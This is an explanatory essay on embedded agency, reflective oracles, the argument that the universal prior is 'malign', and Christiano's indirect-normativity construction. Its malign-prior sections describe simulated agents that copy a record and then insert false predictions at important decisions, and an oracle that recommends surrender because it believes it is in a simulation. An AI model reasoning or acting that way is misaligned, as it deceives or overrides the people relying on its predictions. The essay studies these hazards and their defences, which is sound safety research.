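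Because the mixture doesn't contain the true world, its error bounds change as they did for a capped mixture. The log-loss bound still holds, but the total squared error may grow without limit. If the best program predicts the neighbour's decision correctly 99% of the time and states its confidence accurately, its log loss is about 0.08 bits per decision. At one decision a minute, the bound on total squared error then rises by about 14,700 a year. The predictions may still be good on average, but they are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth.

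For an actual greenhouse, this problem is less serious than it appears. Nobody can build AIXI, so the neighbour's machine must be an ordinary computer. Soares notes that the Standard Model of physics seems computable to any finite precision, although he warns against assuming that present-day physics is correct. If the world is computable, some program in the full mixture describes it with both machines included, so the exact definition doesn't exclude the searching machine.

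The problem returns when a machine has to approximate the definition. Soares considers a predictor that includes only programs of fewer than l bits that take at most t steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor itself more than t steps, and a simulation of any world that contains the predictor takes at least as long. So the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. (The argument about simulators, in the next section, also makes use of this gap.)

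Xia answers that a small program can describe a large one in general terms, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. A capped program might predict, without repeating the controller's calculation, that the controller opens the vents above 25 degrees. Such predictions are enough for routine behaviour, but they are least reliable in unusual conditions, where the controller's detailed calculation might lead it to do something new.

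### Planners that can model one another

Adding the planner to the class by hand doesn't work. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use. Player 1 calculates its best strategy against those on its list, and player 2 adds that strategy to its own list. This changes player 2's beliefs, so its best strategy may change to one that isn't on player 1's list. If player 1 adds it, player 1's best strategy may change, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circle as the core of the *grain of truth problem*, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A solution is a class of strategies that already contains the best responses of players who believe everyone's strategy comes from that class.

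In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, which makes such classes possible. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

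Letting the oracle randomise its answers prevents paradox. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program prints 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program prints 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

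The same thing happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Each player asks the oracle about the other and then chooses the better face. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, so the first would show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time. These probabilities are the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

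*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to build a large class of strategies of this kind. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike states the result for universal agents: a Bayesian agent's class of environments can include other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. Their class contains every computable strategy, along with the best responses for every reasonable prior over the class. They prove two kinds of convergence:

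- If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone.
- If the players don't know the game but it is computable, players who use Thompson sampling approach such an equilibrium.

All of these strategies can be limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as better than anything proved for AIXI itself, and they think the reflective version of AIXI may be underappreciated. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so nobody knows how it would treat improvements to itself.

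A designer who wants an exact definition has to choose a reflective oracle as well as a reference machine, because different oracles can give different answers to the same query. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 1 only if the answer is yes. It can print 1 always, never or half the time without contradiction. The convergence results also assume that all players use the same oracle, but the two growers have no obvious reason to choose the same one.

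### Planners that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles put other planners into the model. A planner can also include itself by predicting its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study one such agent, which conditions the ordinary universal prior on the whole log. The earlier discussion of actions described how its predictions can fail. Wyeth and Hutter say the difficulty arises because the process that chooses the agent's actions is outside the agent's hypothesis class, so they could only analyse the worst case.

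In the same paper, Wyeth and Hutter mention a different mixture that avoids this failure. It uses programs that predict the whole log, including actions, but weights them only by how well they predict the observations. Predicting the agent's actions therefore doesn't increase a program's weight. This mixture dominates AIXI's own, so for any sequence of actions its total log loss exceeds that of AIXI's mixture by at most a constant number of bits. However, it needs predictions that programs may be unable to approximate from below.

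Self-prediction also makes it hard for the planner to compare its options. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain it will take the five, the probability of taking the ten is zero, and calculating the expected result of taking the ten means dividing zero by zero. A small chance of hardware error makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. For example, an agent that always turns left might conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then avoid the right-hand path because it associates that path with being damaged.

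Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict the value of its own actions, starts with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a version whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent, which is a weaker property than optimality. Their construction answers a question left open when Self-AIXI was introduced.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the separation between policy and environment. Its hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions together with everything else. If two greenhouses have identical controllers of 10,000 bits each, a universe can contain one controller and a short instruction to copy it, which takes far fewer than 20,000 bits. A universal prior over such programs therefore gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble the agent itself. The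 paper proves that an agent with this prior always treats its own policy as carrying some information about its environment.

This can change what the agent does. Suppose the two greenhouses share a well. Each earns 3 if both draw sparingly and 1 if both draw heavily. If only one draws heavily, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. A planner that treats its action as coming from outside draws heavily, because that earns 1 more whatever the neighbour does. Let m be the probability that the neighbour makes the same choice. A self-predicting planner expects 3m from drawing sparingly and m + 4(1 − m) from drawing heavily, so it draws sparingly if m is greater than 2/3.

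This reasoning is sensible if the neighbour runs the same program. But an action can also look like evidence when it isn't, as in the example of the prize and the frog. A self-predicting planner could make the same mistake with the heating log by treating its decision to heat as evidence that the day is cold.

The paper's convergence theorem only partly addresses this. If the true universe has positive weight, the agents' predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs, with probability 1. Their behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions that nobody takes. The stronger equilibrium, based on the real similarities between agents, requires further conditions.

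To satisfy the assumption about the true universe, the paper proves that a *reflective universal inductor* exists. This predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It is an alternative to the reflective oracle, and it covers a class of universes that includes every computable one.

### Starting from the world

Soares wanted to restate the problem of prediction itself for an agent that its own environment computes. Solomonoff's version specifies a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions and a distribution over the environments. Soares asks what should replace each of them:

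- **The environments.** Almost no program contains a given agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on all of them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent.
- **The score.** An agent inside the world can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. Someone has to decide whether these count as successes.
- **The distribution.** It should favour simple worlds, but measuring simplicity is harder when the set consists of possible realities instead of programs that print bits.

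Soares offers no answers. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a very general framework in 2012, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of this kind, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares objects that the framework's user must supply a distribution that already expresses all their beliefs about the world.

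Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel give a more detailed answer in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They drop the idea of a program that sends observations to an agent. Each of their hypotheses describes both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation they call the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical world is running.

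Suppose a calculator's display reads 56 after someone enters 7 × 8. If the display would have shown the product whatever it turned out to be, the calculator is computing it. If someone has painted "56" on the glass, the calculator isn't computing the product, because the display would read 56 whatever the product was. Telling the two cases apart requires treating the product as unknown, because an ordinary reasoner who is already certain that it is 56 has no way to consider what the display would have shown if it were different.

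The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory represents this kind of ignorance with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), an interview with Kosoy, the host Daniel Filan recalls the example of a hypothesis that describes the even-numbered bits of a sequence and leaves the odd-numbered ones completely open. He asks what would be lost by averaging over the possibilities. Kosoy first answers that it is unclear how to take such an average in infinitely many dimensions. Averaging would also turn "no idea" into a definite probability, which an agent might then bet on. An infra-Bayesian agent instead chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the whole set.

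Under this theory, an agent locates itself wherever the world is running the agent's program. Damage to the greenhouse computer then matters directly, because it stops the world from running the controller's program. Nobody has to specify where actions enter. The theory also allows for several copies of the agent, since the world may run the same program in more than one place.

However, its *monotonicity principle* has the odd consequence that an agent cannot prefer that the world run fewer computations. Such an agent could not consider a simulation of someone suffering worse than no simulation, although many people would. For the greenhouse, the more immediate obstacle is that the designer would have to express "healthy plants" in terms of which computations the world runs and what they return, and a record of camera images and temperatures doesn't show how to do that.

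## When the best-fitting program is another world

Christiano warned in 2011 that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may describe the whole universe. Such a program also needs a rule for finding the person's answers in that universe. A program for some other universe, with its own rule, might fit the same record of behaviour and be even shorter.

### A universe and an extraction rule

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu compares four programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours.

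The program for our universe does far more computation than the programs for the person or the Earth, but it may still be shorter, and the universal prior depends on a program's length, not its running time. Similarly, a program that prints every whole number up to 10¹⁰⁰ is shorter than one that prints a single hundred-digit number with no pattern. The laws of physics and a simple starting state might take only a few thousand bits to specify, whereas the soil, staff and local weather of one greenhouse took 10 million bits in an earlier example.

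The program also needs an *extraction rule*, which specifies which bits of the simulated world to compare with the record. Part of the rule's length is easy to estimate. Picking out one cubic millimetre of the observable universe, which has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, takes about 298 bits. Picking out one millisecond in 13.8 billion years, to mark the start of the record, takes another 69. The rule must also follow the sensor as the Earth moves and convert voltages in a chip into zeros and ones. If some physical events are random, the program must also specify which of the possible histories led to this greenhouse, and that could take more bits than everything else together.

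Such a program can fail as a definition of a person even if it has predicted every answer so far. Its extraction rule might read the signals from a keyboard. If a colleague types the next answer, the program returns the colleague's answer, because nothing in it separates the person from the rest of the universe. This matters less for the greenhouse, whose owner wants to predict the log regardless of what causes its entries.

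In his 2011 essay, Christiano also described hazards involving other agents. Someone with far greater resources might simulate the experiment that produced the person's answers, and might be able to alter what happens in it. The person might also realise that others are using the answers as a definition, and shape the answers accordingly. Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity might remove one or another of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

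### Agents who copy the record

In 2016 Christiano turned the possibility of outside interference into a general argument that the universal prior is "malign". It has five steps:

1. Some universes have very short programs and last long enough for intelligent agents to evolve and spread. Xu's example is the Game of Life, in which a simple rule determines which cells on a grid are alive at each step.
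2. The agents work out their own physics. They realise that their universe is a short program on some reference machines, and that some extraction rules would read places they control.
3. They simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. They reproduce those people's records in the places that short extraction rules are most likely to read. A program made of their universe and such a rule then fits the record perfectly.
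5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they display whatever will lead to the decision they want.

In a search over policies, the last step would require little subtlety. The agents could display high rewards after the actions they favour and low rewards after all others, and the search would return a policy that takes those actions. (Their universe would need a place where the policy's actions enter, but so does a simulation of ours.)

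Xu uses an invented programming language to show how the shortest way to produce a result can rely on something the designers did not intend. The language works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. Python's "exec" command runs any quoted text as a program, and quoted text is exempt from the repetition. The shortest version of almost any program therefore types out "exec" with the repeated letters and puts everything else in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, they would not apply to the quoted part. Similarly, a simple universe whose inhabitants model ours might be a shorter way to produce the record than a direct description.

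Xu argues that the agents' program needs no extra bits to switch from predicting well to deceiving. The program contains only a physics, a starting state and an extraction rule, and its output changes because of what the agents decide to do. Program C, by contrast, needed 7 more bits than A because it had to include an instruction to switch from alternating bits to zeros.

### The comparison in bits

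Assume that both kinds of program fit the record equally well, so that only their lengths matter. The two totals are

ordinary program = our physics + extraction rule for our sensor,

other world = its physics + extraction rule for its signal + log₂(1/a) + log₂(1/s),

where a is the chance that the agents try to influence the prior at all, and s is the share of their signals that copy our record instead of somebody else's. Each physics includes a starting state. These numbers are invented:

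| Term | Ordinary program | Other world |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extraction rule | 800 | 200 |
| Chance that the agents try, 1 in 1,000 | – | 10 |
| Share spent on our record, 1 in 10¹⁸ | – | 60 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,270 |

The program for the other world is 530 bits shorter than the ordinary program, so it outweighs it by 2⁵³⁰ to 1. The rule for extracting its signal is short because the agents chose the signal to be easy to find, whereas nobody installed the greenhouse's sensors to be easy to find.

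If the chance that the agents try were one in a trillion, the other world's total would rise by only 30 bits. Our record's share matters much more. Suppose the agents had no preference among records and copied every possible one in proportion to its weight under the prior. Our record's share would then be about 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰, the weight of the ordinary program. The other world's total would be 3,010 bits, and it would lose to the ordinary program by 1,210 bits. With the other terms fixed, the two programs tie when the share contributes 590 bits.

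The argument therefore depends on how narrowly the agents can choose their targets. They have no reason to copy the temperature inside a star or a dust cloud, because nobody bases a decision on it. They can also ignore people whose reference machine requires a long program for the agents' universe, since the agents would have little influence over them. This narrowing is known as the "anthropic update".

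Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for the extraction rule, and rounds the total of 14 up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain. His evidence for it is a pattern of 10 live cells that grows forever and one of 12 cells that copies itself in a related game, and both are far from intelligent life. He therefore gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

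Xu's estimates of how much the agents gain from aiming are much further apart. In one passage, he guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable reference machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. This would save the agents only 30 to 40 bits, less than the 128 bits for their universe. In another, he guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to single out an important decision made with one particular version of the prior. The smaller figure leaves out what the agents gain by ignoring universes in which nobody uses the prior. The larger one implies that the ordinary program is about a million bytes long, presumably because finding our sensor takes so many bits. Depending on the estimate, the agents lose by about 90 bits or win by millions, so the argument could work, but these estimates don't establish that it does.

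### Can agents aim at an output they can't see?

Michael Cohen, whose arguments about reward tampering came up earlier, replied in 2021 that such agents do not make up most of the prior. His main reason is that they can't observe the program's output. The extraction rule copies bits out of the simulated world and leaves no trace in it. For every rule that prints 1 when a certain event occurs, an equally short rule prints 0 for the same event, so even agents who understood their physics completely wouldn't know which places affect the output, or how.

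Christiano answered that only some of the possible rules have to read the agents' signal correctly. Suppose the agents encode our record in flashes of light, with blue for 1 and red for 0. Half of the rules that read the flashes use the opposite code and print every bit reversed, so the first bit of the real record eliminates them. The remaining rules print the agents' message exactly, including any false continuation. The agents therefore lose one bit to the uncertainty about the code, and the same uncertainty applies to the ordinary program's sensor. The agents can also send many signals at once.

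Cohen doubted that sensible agents would spend resources on something so unlikely to work. Christiano replied that they could keep most of their influence while trying less often. For example, if they outweigh the ordinary program 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the weight, and they would still have 99.8% if they made half as many attempts.

A stronger part of Cohen's reply describes a rival program with no scheming agents. It searches all possible worlds for records on which somebody bases an important decision using the universal prior, then prints one at random, weighted by the prior. This narrows the choice of records as much as the agents do, but without anyone who has a reason to change the continuation. In the example, the program would also need 60 bits to specify our record, so it would outweigh the other world if the instruction to search took fewer than 1,210 bits.

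Christiano argued in 2016 that describing the prior inside one of its own programs usually takes more bits than describing a universe in which agents evolve and work it out for themselves. Cohen thought the agents' route involves the same overhead, and roughly estimated 30 bits for the direct program and 96 for the agents, with wide margins. Neither has written such a program. The direct one would need a formal definition of an important decision, which nobody has, whereas evolved agents could recognise important decisions without one. This favours Christiano's view, but it doesn't settle the question, because the difference may be only a few dozen bits.

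The agents also can't reach some easily described places. The shortest extraction rule for the Game of Life might read one of the first live cells at the first step, long before any agents exist. Xu replies that a rule needs few extra bits to start at a very late step if that step has a short description, such as 2²⁰⁰. The ordinary program must also specify a late starting time, so it needs extra bits too.

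### Agents who can't compute the prior

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist disputes the step in which the agents look for people who use the prior. Agents in a computable universe can't compute the prior, so they can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. But people who need answers in a reasonable time would choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before printing its first useful bit is extremely slow. The agents would therefore have almost no influence on the practical substitutes, which they could reason about, and they couldn't reason about the exact prior well enough to benefit from their influence on it.

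nostalgebraist adds a problem of timing. Suppose the people whom the agents simulate use a method that runs the program for the agents' own universe. The agents' simulation then contains a copy of the agents, which runs much more slowly than they do. By the time they see which of their signals affects the decision, the moment to send it has long passed in their own universe. They would have to predict the distant future of the simulated world instead of watching it.

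The first commenter compared the agents to one of ten experts who advise a government. An expert can guess which signals of reliability the government looks for, and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government and all its advisers. Agents could likewise understand the prior well enough to influence it without computing it. nostalgebraist answered that an approximation can miss the most important feature of a system, even if it is very accurate elsewhere. The thin layer of slow air next to a wing fills almost none of the space around an aircraft, but a theory that ignores it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. When the system being approximated contains approximations of itself, small errors may build up from one level to the next.

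This objection is stronger against some steps of the argument than others. The agents don't need the prior to reproduce our log, because the greenhouse's sensors produced it without using the prior. They need only enough computing power to simulate the greenhouse and its surroundings. But they do need to predict how we would use the prior. Since we can't compute the prior either, a machine that uses the definition will reach approximate conclusions about it by reasoning. The agents would have to simulate or guess that reasoning, and their effort would achieve nothing if the reasoning led the machine to ignore them.

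That would weaken their motive, but some agents might still try. In the example, lowering the chance that they try from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 10 bits.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on the embedded agents described in the previous section, used to reject the argument. He thought that predictions from the universal prior were simply good reasoning, not the result of an attack. If the prior gives a high probability to our living in a simulation whose owners may interfere, then in his view we should expect interference too.

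In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly withdraws this objection. He uses the name Predictoria for the world where people use the prior, and Adversaria for the world that tries to influence them. He had assumed that Adversaria saves no bits, because its program also has to pick out one planet in Predictoria. He now thinks that its program can leave out most of this information, because Adversaria's agents care only about planets with decision-makers. The universal prior does not assume that its data come from a machine doing the predicting, although any machine that predicts our world is part of our world. An ordinary program therefore has to use bits to specify a fact that we would take for granted.

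Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion. Suppose that both worlds have the same physics, and that Adversaria builds a trillion full-scale copies of Predictoria. If finding one copy takes about as many bits as finding the original, the copies together lead the original by 40 bits. Dai assumes that civilisations commonly go on to run such simulations. He also suggests that the simulators could stop a copy after interfering with it and start a new one from the unaltered history, which would keep the copies' total weight from falling over time.

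Wyeth still has several doubts. Adversaria needs a short program and a great deal of computing power, and it has to produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late time may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other mathematical universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with inhabitants of other worlds who have the same ambition, which could be hard for agents who can't compute the prior.

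Six such doubts that each left one chance in a thousand would take 60 bits from Adversaria. That would reduce a lead of 530 bits only to 470, but it would reverse Dai's lead of 40. Wyeth believes that any advantage Adversaria starts with is modest. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters for AI safety at all.

### Should a reasoner believe that it is in another world?

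If other worlds have most of the weight, trusting the prior about temperatures but overruling it about where the thermometer is may seem inconsistent. Wyeth compares the argument to one for the existence of God, in which a conscious being is surprised to exist as a thinking thing instead of a rock, and so infers a creator who takes an interest in it. He first thought that any good use of Occam's razor would reject this reasoning. He now thinks that the universal prior gives it more weight than people would, because of the same misplaced surprise.

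*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* illustrates a different reason for people and a predictor to disagree. Humans ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with an alien civilisation or of accepting its demands. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute and contains only itself and its observations. It believes the simulation's owners favour the aliens and will show it an approving president if it recommends surrender, so it recommends surrender. A farmer whose planet the aliens take over points out that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle accepts that this would be a good argument for him if he existed, but it thinks he probably doesn't.

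The oracle's probabilities might therefore be useless to the farmer even if they are right for the oracle. The same essay attributes this mostly to the question the humans asked. They should have asked for values weighted by importance instead of probabilities, because a decision usually matters far more in the real world than in a small simulation. Suppose the oracle assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation, but a real decision matters a million times as much. A recommendation that gains 1 unit in the real world and loses 1 in the simulation then has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000 − 0.999, or about 999 units.

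This remedy works because a simulator with limited resources can run only so many simulations, but the universal prior sets no such limit. With the invented numbers above, the real greenhouse would have to matter more than 2⁵³⁰ times as much as the other world before it affected the choice. Most owners would want rewards in other worlds to count for nothing, but to state that, the formal task would need a definition of "the real greenhouse" that applies to every program in the mixture. The designer used the universal prior because nobody could write such a definition.

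So the answer depends on what the designer wants from the model. If the designer is asking where a certain string of bits comes from, other worlds are legitimate hypotheses and can't be excluded just because they are strange. But a definition that is supposed to represent one particular greenhouse fails if it yields a mixture dominated by other worlds, even if that mixture is a sound answer to the first question.

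### What the defences leave open

**Time limits** may not exclude the agents, even though the agents need a long history before they can do anything. A speed prior such as S_Kt adds only one bit each time the running time doubles. If our universe and the agents' both take 10¹²⁰ steps to simulate, each program becomes 399 bits longer and the gap between them stays the same. Such a prior might even widen the gap in the agents' favor. Simulating quantum mechanics exactly on an ordinary computer would incur an enormous penalty, for reasons given in an earlier section. Agents in a universe whose physics takes less computation could predict our record with clever approximations they had discovered themselves, which the program would not have to specify.

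A hard cap removes both universes but leaves engineering formulas, other quick methods, and anything else that fits within the cap. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign too, because a program that solves a problem quickly may work by searching for another program and then running it. Commenters on Wyeth's essay disagreed about whether the usual error bounds exclude this danger. The bounds limit the total error, but a hidden agent may need only one false prediction at the right moment.

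More data helps surprisingly little, because the agents copy the record correctly until they interfere. Suppose they are equally likely to interfere at any of 1,000 important decisions. After 500 of these pass normally, half of the agents' programs survive, so their lead has fallen by only one bit. After 999, it has fallen by about 10. Wyeth notes that only a limited number of moments can have short descriptions, since there are, for example, fewer than 2²¹ descriptions of 20 bits or less. Moments that a short description can single out for interference must therefore become rare, and a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a world of this kind. But this could take many years, and the important decisions may come before then.

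**A random reference machine** would make it harder for the agents to know where they have influence. The designer could use precise historical data to choose the machine, so that the agents would have to simulate that history exactly to identify it. Xu estimates that this would remove an advantage of 20 to 30 bits, which would matter if the competing programs had similar weights. Agents with enough computing power could still simulate the history, and a randomly chosen machine might have other faults, such as a dogmatic prior.

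Agents in different worlds might cancel each other out if they try to influence the same decision in different directions. But if one world's program is 10 bits shorter than the next, it has about 1,000 times as much weight. Xu adds that the agents in a hundred equally matched worlds could each try only 1% of the time, so that each would succeed in about one case in a hundred.

**A different decision theory** might remove the agents' motive. One commenter on Wyeth's essay argues that simulators will interfere only if interference works, so a reasoner who would ignore them gives them no reason to start. Another replies that any reasoner needs beliefs about its situation to choose, and malign programs affect those beliefs directly. The reasoner might predict that most of its options lead to disaster, with no sign that this prediction came from another world. Xu considers a similar policy for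 whole civilisations. If nobody used the universal prior for important decisions, nobody would gain by influencing it, but this fails if even a few civilisations haven't heard of the problem.

**Changing what the hypotheses describe** is the most ambitious defence. In a review posted with Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem can arise without the universal prior, given only a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out what other universes are likely to contain, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. Such hypotheses have to explain why the observations come from this particular sensor, and ordinary ones need a longer extraction rule to do so than malign ones. She expects the same weakness in speed priors and neural networks, and thinks that any robust defence must abandon hypotheses of this kind, as her infra-Bayesian physicalism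 does. For the greenhouse, that brings back the difficulty of expressing "healthy plants" in terms of which computations the world runs.

A designer can also keep the stakes low, so that agents with limited interest in our world would spend little of their effort on tomatoes. If that share of their effort takes more than 590 bits to specify, the ordinary program stays ahead in the example. This protection disappears when the defined model governs something valuable enough to attract them. Xu gives the extreme case of using the universal prior to define the goal of a system that will control the entire future. He expects the resulting goal would probably belong to the inhabitants of some simulated universe.

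## Defining a person's considered judgement

Profit was only a stand-in for what the owner means by running the greenhouse well. The owner probably couldn't write down the real standard, but might recognise whether a plan meets it, given enough time to think. A person is also a physical system whose outputs somebody can record, so the method that defines a model of the greenhouse can define a model of its owner. A plan's score would then be the verdict the modelled owner reaches after long reflection.

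The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach *indirect normativity*. The designer specifies a process for working out what is good, and the machine takes its goal from the result. Christiano published a formal version in April 2012.

### A person, a terminal and a number

The construction has five steps.

1. Record a person. One way is to measure the person's brain in great detail. Another is to put the person in a closed room with a computer terminal and log everything the screen shows and everything the person types.
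2. Condition the universal prior on the record. The defined model that results, H, gives a probability for whatever the person might type after any sequence of displays.
3. Define an environment, T, in which H can think. T is a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited speed and memory.
4. Let H and T exchange messages for as long as H likes, until H enters a final number between 0 and 1. Call this number U.
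5. Ask the search for the policy with the highest expected U.

*Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the modelled person as the simplest system that matches high-resolution data about a real human. That version uses only one program, while the full mixture includes every program that fits the data. Since all the verdicts lie between 0 and 1, programs with a combined weight of 1% can change a policy's score by at most 0.01.

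A typed log contains far less evidence about a person's brain than brain measurements do. Someone who types 2,000 words a day for a year produces about 4 million characters, which carry roughly 4 million bits of information, since English text carries about one bit per character. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, so the log leaves most of the brain's state undetermined. If the designer uses brain measurements, however, they must also define how brain activity turns into typed messages.

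T is easier to specify than H. Either the mathematical definition of a Turing machine or a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do. The main difficulty is a program that never stops. If H starts one by accident, T never returns a result and H never enters a number. T could interrupt any program after a million years, but then H couldn't run longer calculations on purpose. One participant in the 2012 discussion of the proposal suggested keeping the limit and giving T a halting oracle, which would make U harder to reason about but no less exact. The designer must also choose a value, such as 0, to use if H never answers.

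The definition of U doesn't mention the policy that is supposed to maximise it. In Christiano's version, what the person can do inside T connects the two. With unlimited computing, the person can simulate worlds like ours, find one in which somebody has built a machine to maximise U, watch what the machine does, and enter a number that reflects how well it behaved. A participant in the discussion compared this to a trade. The people in the simulation care about our world but can't change it, so they use their control of the number to influence the machine, which can change our world but cares only about the number.

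A search that scores each candidate separately needs a more direct link. H can output a function V that assigns every policy a number between 0 and 1, and the formal task becomes

π* = argmax Σ P(ν | record) · E[V_ν(π)], over all policies π,

where the sum runs over the programs ν in H, and V_ν is the function the person would write if ν were the right program. Christiano came to prefer a function of this kind, because the designer doesn't have to settle in advance what a utility function should be about. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, leaves open whether scoring actions can fully replace the more usual scoring of worlds.

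### Why H predicts answers instead of revealing goals

It would be simpler to infer the owner's goals from the record and give those to the search, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. If the owner often leaves the vents shut on hot afternoons, they may want healthy plants but forget to open the vents, they may enjoy the heat, or they may be following a habit that serves no purpose.

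Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations can't settle such questions. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R, which represents the goals, and a *planner* p, which turns goals into behaviour, errors included. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Many pairs explain the same policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
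| Pursues R, but forgets things | High when the plants are healthy |
| Maximises R perfectly | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
| Minimises R perfectly | 0 for doing what π does, 1 for anything else |
| Does what π does, whatever R is | 0 for everything |

The last three pairs are absurd as accounts of a person, but they are short. Each needs only a description of π and a brief instruction. No pair that explains π can be much shorter, because the pair together with the instruction "apply p to R" is also a description of π. If π takes 10 million bits and the instructions take 100 each, the absurd pairs have about 10,000,100 bits and no pair has fewer than about 9,999,900. A sensible pair could still be up to 200 bits shorter than the absurd ones, which would be decisive. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will more likely be longer, because it must also specify which parts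 of the behaviour are mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

Experiments don't help here, though they did with the heating log. All four pairs predict the same action in every possible situation, so no new input can separate them. If the owner says "I forgot the vents", that statement is one more piece of behaviour, and all four pairs predict it. Choosing among the pairs requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals.

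H avoids this problem because the construction uses only H's answers. Two programs that always type the same messages lead to the same V, whatever goals an observer might attribute to them. But H also reproduces the person's errors. If the person forgets things, becomes tired or believes flattering arguments, so does H, and the construction relies on the person to notice and correct these faults during the reflection.

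*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that even a perfect model of someone's brain shows only what that person would conclude, which may be wrong. The choice of person would also be extremely controversial, and philosophers disagree about the methods of ethics as well as its conclusions. The construction can at least leave the choice of method to H. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* favors Christiano's design over the rival one discussed there because it assumes less about what morality is. The comment also raises a worry that applies to both designs. People's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play, and some may want to protect those views from further reflection.

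### Reasoning about a number nobody can calculate

An ideal search needs only the definition of U. A real machine couldn't run H through a century of thought, let alone run every program that H might start in T. In 2012, a critic compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon whose residents would work on the problem. The reply was that the machine only has to reason about what such people would conclude, so nobody has to build the city.

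Christiano argues for this on the grounds that people can already do some of the reasoning. Nobody can calculate U, but anyone who understands the definition can be fairly confident that a decent person, after long thought, would give a low number to a plan involving torture. A machine that reasons as well as we do should reach the same conclusion. It could also study living people and ask them questions, because their behaviour is evidence about H.

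A critic answered with a counterexample using a *cryptographic hash*, a function that is easy to calculate but that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. Suppose the designer gives the machine only a hash of the brain measurements. The definition of H now begins with a brute-force search for the record that produces this hash, then conditions the prior on that record as before. With unlimited computing the search would succeed, so H and U are unchanged. People who know where the hash came from can still be confident that U counts against torture. But the hash is just a string of arbitrary digits to a machine that has only the definition, so the machine can't infer that a person is involved.

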